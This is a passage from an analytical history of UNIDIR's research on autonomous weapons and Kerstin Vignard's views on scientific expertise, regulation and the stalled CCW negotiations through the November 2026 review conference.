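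According to another UNIDIR invitation, *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), Vignard was due to speak that November about autonomous systems at sea, the subject of the fourth paper. Experts expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea, where there are fewer objects to confuse them, but policy-makers had paid little attention to their use there.

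At the 2016 event, Scharre spoke about "flash war", the possibility that autonomous weapons could react to one another and escalate a crisis before people could intervene. He compared this to "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms interact at high speed and prices collapse. On the same panel, Borrie asked delegates whether anyone had systematically mapped how such weapons might endanger people by accident (*Unintentional risks*, 2016).

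The event on bias linked UNIDIR's work most directly to the people running the talks. UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) lists Gill, who was about to chair the first GGE meeting, as the respondent. The scheduled speakers were O'Neil, a data scientist, and Danks, a philosopher who studies machine learning. UNIDIR then developed the discussion into the ninth paper, with help from Danks.

### Readers and influence

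Specialists read the papers soon after they appeared. In November 2014, CNAS's *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* summarised the second paper and called it an important contribution. CNAS also cited Borrie's talk on accidents in its work on the risks of autonomous weapons. But CNAS was connected to UNIDIR through Scharre, who attended the institute's expert meeting on accidents and advised it on the AI primer.

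Scharre's role in the primer drew criticism. The day before the April 2018 meeting, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman noted in *Unpriming the pump* (2018) that the primer named no authors. She inferred from its acknowledgement to Scharre that it represented CNAS's views well. An acknowledgement cannot show how much of the text reflects his opinions, but Suchman had a point, because delegates who relied on UNIDIR for neutral advice could not tell whose judgment they were reading.

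There is much less evidence that the work changed a government's position. Meaningful human control was already the main point of common ground in May 2014, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), so UNIDIR's later paper cannot explain the initial support. The Netherlands made the concept part of its policy in 2016, but it was evidently interested before it could read the paper, since it had funded the work and a Dutch diplomat was due to close the October 2014 event.

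In 2021, UNIDIR matched findings from its studies to the topics on the GGE's agenda. This shows that the institute considered its work relevant, not that delegates used it. Bias is a more specific connection between UNIDIR's work and the talks. *The issue of bias* (Colijn and Podar, 2024) reported that by September 2024 the rolling text referred to unwanted bias in data sets and to automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. UNIDIR had explained both to delegates by 2018. It may have helped to put them on the agenda, but six years had passed, and by then many other people were warning about biased algorithms.

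## Her 2018 essay and the prospects for regulation or a ban

UNIDIR's papers gave delegates the science secondhand. In April 2018, soon after the GGE's second session, Vignard (2018) argued in *Manifestos and open letters*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that scientists should explain it to governments themselves. She noted that the views were hers and not those of UNIDIR, its sponsors or the United Nations, which makes the essay the best evidence of what she thought about the talks while she worked for the institute.

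### Why open letters were not enough

Vignard wrote that every delegation in Geneva had people who knew arms control, but only a few had specialists in artificial intelligence or robotics. She therefore thought the open letter of August 2017 was significant. In it, researchers and company founders in AI and robotics urged the CCW's parties to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and to protect civilians from their misuse, and warned that there was not much time.

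The letter reminded her of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which 11 prominent scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates, warned of the dangers of nuclear weapons. The manifesto, which grew out of the concerns of the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, said that the experts who knew most were the most gloomy. Vignard qualified the comparison with AI, writing that not all scientists were convinced that autonomous weapons were dangerous, although those who were had been the most vocal, and that most were enthusiastic about AI in general.

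The manifesto attracted a lot of attention and led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists, diplomats and military officers could discuss such problems in depth. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Vignard conceded that many people would think the manifesto had limited effect on nuclear disarmament in the end. The comparison therefore supports her only up to a point, since it shows that a warning can lead to lasting contact between scientists and governments, but that decades of such contact need not bring disarmament.

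She worried most that governments would dismiss warnings from a distance as advocacy. Legal scholars had gone beyond expressing concern by identifying particular questions that autonomy raised for humanitarian law, and philosophers had contributed specific ethical approaches. She wanted scientists to be equally specific about the technology.

Scientists could take part in the talks because the CCW was "refreshingly open" by the standards of arms control. Observers could often speak in the meetings and organise side events. In 2017 the chair invited many scientific experts, but few scientists came without an invitation to speak. Vignard urged more of them to attend, along with professional societies and companies. She also asked governments to put independent scientists on their delegations and to encourage others to register as observers.

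### Four unsolved technical problems

Vignard thought scientists were best qualified to tell governments which technical problems were still unsolved. She named four open problems in AI research and said they were particularly acute for autonomous weapons, but did not explain why.

The first was explainability, the ability to understand how a system arrives at its output. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether a weapon is likely to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If the weapon hits a bus, investigators need to know whether the fault lay with the commander, the software or the data. The large neural networks behind much of modern AI make this difficult. Schraagen (2024) writes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that a network that calculates with tens of millions of parameters is inherently incomprehensible to people.

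Bias in training data and models was another, and UNIDIR published a paper on it the same year. A system trained mostly on pictures of one region might mistake a farmer's truck in another for a military vehicle. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the customer can complain and the bank can correct the mistake, but a person misidentified by a weapon usually has no chance to object.

Vignard also mentioned failures in environments the designers did not anticipate. Engineers can test a weapon only in conditions they have thought of, and war tends to produce unexpected ones. A driverless car that cannot interpret its surroundings can often pull over, but a weapon already diving at its target may not be able to stop.

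The last problem she raised was that an adversary can craft inputs or training data to make a system fail. Schraagen notes that small changes to an image may easily fool a neural network that classifies it. An enemy might paint a pattern on its tanks so that a weapon ignores them, or tamper with the training data long before a war. Many civilian systems face this problem too, but a weapon will always have opponents with a strong reason to deceive it.

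These faults are good reasons for caution, and perhaps for a moratorium, but they do not justify a permanent ban. Engineers may fix some of them, partly because, as Vignard pointed out, people will want answers before they trust AI with medical diagnoses or cars. The moral objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on these faults.

### The campaigners' reply

Supporters of the open letters could fairly reply that the letters drew public attention to a subject few people would otherwise have heard of. One of the letters prompted Vignard's essay. Support for a ban also grew in these years, although there is no good evidence that the letters caused this.

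Some of the worried scientists had already come to Geneva. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was among the experts who briefed the 2015 meeting and urged governments to act soon because AI was progressing rapidly, according to the Carnegie Council article. Vignard acknowledged that some researchers had addressed meetings and held side events as members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The signatories of the 2017 letter had also offered the talks technical advice, which nobody seems to have accepted, so scientists were not solely to blame for their absence.

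Judging by what she wrote later, Vignard would answer that most of these scientists came as campaigners. In her chapter of Schraagen's book, she described the missing group as industry and researchers "who are not members of an advocacy group". This standard is demanding because a week in Geneva takes time and money, and the researchers most willing to spend them are those with a cause. She seems to have recognised this by 2023, when she wrote that governments must find ways to "incentivize or compel" technologists and companies to take part.

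### What she said about regulation

In 2018 Vignard said very little about how the talks should end. She wrote that scientists could help to shape the "eventual regulation" of autonomous weapons. The phrase implies that some regulation will come, but not when, or whether it will be legally binding. The essay does not mention a ban, but regulation can include prohibitions, so her wording does not show whether she supported one. UNIDIR's 2014 paper had been just as noncommittal, listing a ban, a moratorium, national self-regulation and waiting as options without choosing among them. Vignard still had to work with governments on every side, which may be why she was equally reserved when writing in a personal capacity.

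She stated her later view most clearly in her chapter for Schraagen, which she wrote at Johns Hopkins in the first half of 2023 and published in 2024. She wrote that a legally binding instrument on military uses of AI was "difficult to conceive in the current geopolitical environment". She argued that states could not easily negotiate new law because relations between them had deteriorated after Russia invaded Ukraine, and because key states in the CCW thought AI-enabled weapons did not require new rules.

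This was a forecast, not opposition to a treaty, and it concerned military AI as a whole, which includes logistics, medical care and software that advises commanders. For that wider subject she recommended voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, with governments that already had policies helping others to write theirs. She thought it was too soon to put military AI on the UN's agenda, because consensus talks produce "the floor, not the ceiling". But she wanted separate talks on LAWS to continue in parallel, and she expressly left open which forum should ultimately deal with them. UNIDIR's current head, Robin Geiss, similarly told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present climate, although countries broadly agreed that people must keep control over the use of force.

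In the chapter, Vignard was also much more critical of how states had organised the talks on LAWS. They had held them in a forum for "dumb" weapons such as landmines, so many delegates expected to discuss an object and its technical specifications. This led to arguments about definitions. Some delegations kept returning to remotely controlled drones, and others talked about AI in general. UNIDIR had warned against starting with technology or definitions, and Vignard cites a 2014 work under her own name for that warning. This suggests that she wrote some of the institute's early advice, though the work could have been a talk.

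### From guiding principles to deadlock

The GGE made its clearest progress in the two years after the essay, agreeing on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. In them, the group confirmed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine, but it did not prohibit any particular weapon. In VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an account of an expert discussion, one speaker called the 2019 session the turning point and said the group had made little progress towards binding rules since.

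Vignard, too, dated the stagnation from 2020. The pandemic prevented most meetings that year, and the CCW's review conference in December 2021 failed to agree on anything substantial. States promised to "intensify" their discussions but scheduled fewer days for them in 2022. At a five-day session that year, Russia used the rules of procedure to block the first two days and allowed only informal talks on the other three. It complained that sanctions made it harder for its experts to travel.

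Supporters of new rules also began to use the General Assembly, where Russia had no veto. Kmentt (2026), an Austrian ambassador, described this from Austria's point of view in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*. Seventy states backed a joint statement in 2022. The following year, Austria and ten other countries put forward the Assembly's first resolution on LAWS, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2024, set up informal consultations. The Assembly adopted both. They gave a voice to countries outside the CCW, which has few members in South-East Asia, but did not start treaty negotiations.

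The openness that Vignard had praised also turned out to depend on the consent of every state. Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) recounted in *Article 36 Podcast episode 15* that in May 2023 the GGE, at Russia's request, excluded civil society and other observers from the final negotiation of its report. The CCW was still far more accessible than the UN's early cybersecurity talks, which were held entirely in private. But scientists who followed her advice and registered as observers could be excluded when governments settled the text.

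### The 2026 review conference

The GGE then worked on its rolling text under a three-year mandate. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that delegations were still discussing the draft that March, with one session left. At that session, the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, and clearly wants a treaty, but his account of the November review conference is the most detailed.

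UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the conference launch them. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference had begun badly, however, with Russia blocking the agenda on the Monday, and the proposal became weaker as the week went on. Løvold recorded these versions:

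| Stage | What states would do |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
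| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

States accepted the last version, which gives them until 2028 and does not commit them to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reported. The optimistic view has some merit, since states now have a deadline and a document to produce, whereas the 2013 mandate only asked them to discuss questions. But Russia or the United States can still prevent the document from becoming a protocol.

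### Missing expertise or opposed interests

Vignard's 2018 diagnosis fits the early years quite well, when many delegates were still learning the subject. In 2023 she still believed that the talks would have benefited from much more independent technical advice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also called for technical expertise to inform regulation, and said that researchers had studied the effects of AI on combat and military decisions too little. The United Nations' published agenda for the GGE's 2026 sessions included bringing in legal, military and technological expertise, so states had at least acknowledged the need in their agenda.

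A lack of expertise does not explain the result in November 2026. Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which delegates can understand without technical training. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. The United States, which also worked to weaken the text, had ample expertise. It had published a detailed policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the talks began, and it has many of the world's leading AI companies. Before the conference opened, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to oppose binding negotiations. Both are major arms producers that want more freedom to develop such weapons.

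By Vignard's account, policy-makers in the UN's cybersecurity talks, which she knew well, also differed widely in how well they understood the technology, and the expert groups did not engage with industry or civil society. Four of the six groups that met between 2004 and 2021 still agreed on a report, and the 2015 group produced 11 norms of responsible behaviour. These groups had an easier task than the GGE because they had at most 25 members and their norms were voluntary. But they show that governments can agree without outside scientists if they want to and the agreement does not bind them.

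Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, were more hopeful about what states wanted. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) found that governments weighed more nuanced considerations in private than they expressed in the talks, where the choice seemed to be simply for or against a treaty. States shared some common ground but needed more political will and leadership to turn it into an agreement. If that is right, better discussion might have narrowed some differences, but it would not have been enough to produce an agreement, and under the consensus rule even one unwilling government could block it.

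A lack of expertise probably explains much of the slow start, and conflicting interests explain most of the delay since 2019. Vignard had moved toward this view by 2023, when she named two obstacles to new law, both political. Her earlier argument still has some force, because how a government sees its interests depends partly on what it believes about the technology. If scientists convinced generals that an enemy could easily fool these weapons, the generals might want fewer of them, but there is little sign of this so far.

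The voluntary approach that Vignard recommended for military AI has met resistance from the same governments. More than 60 countries supported the call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in the Netherlands in February 2023. The United States also launched its own declaration there, and Vignard thought it was positioning itself to lead on the subject. But CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration at the third summit, in Spain. These governments are evidently reluctant to accept even non-binding commitments.
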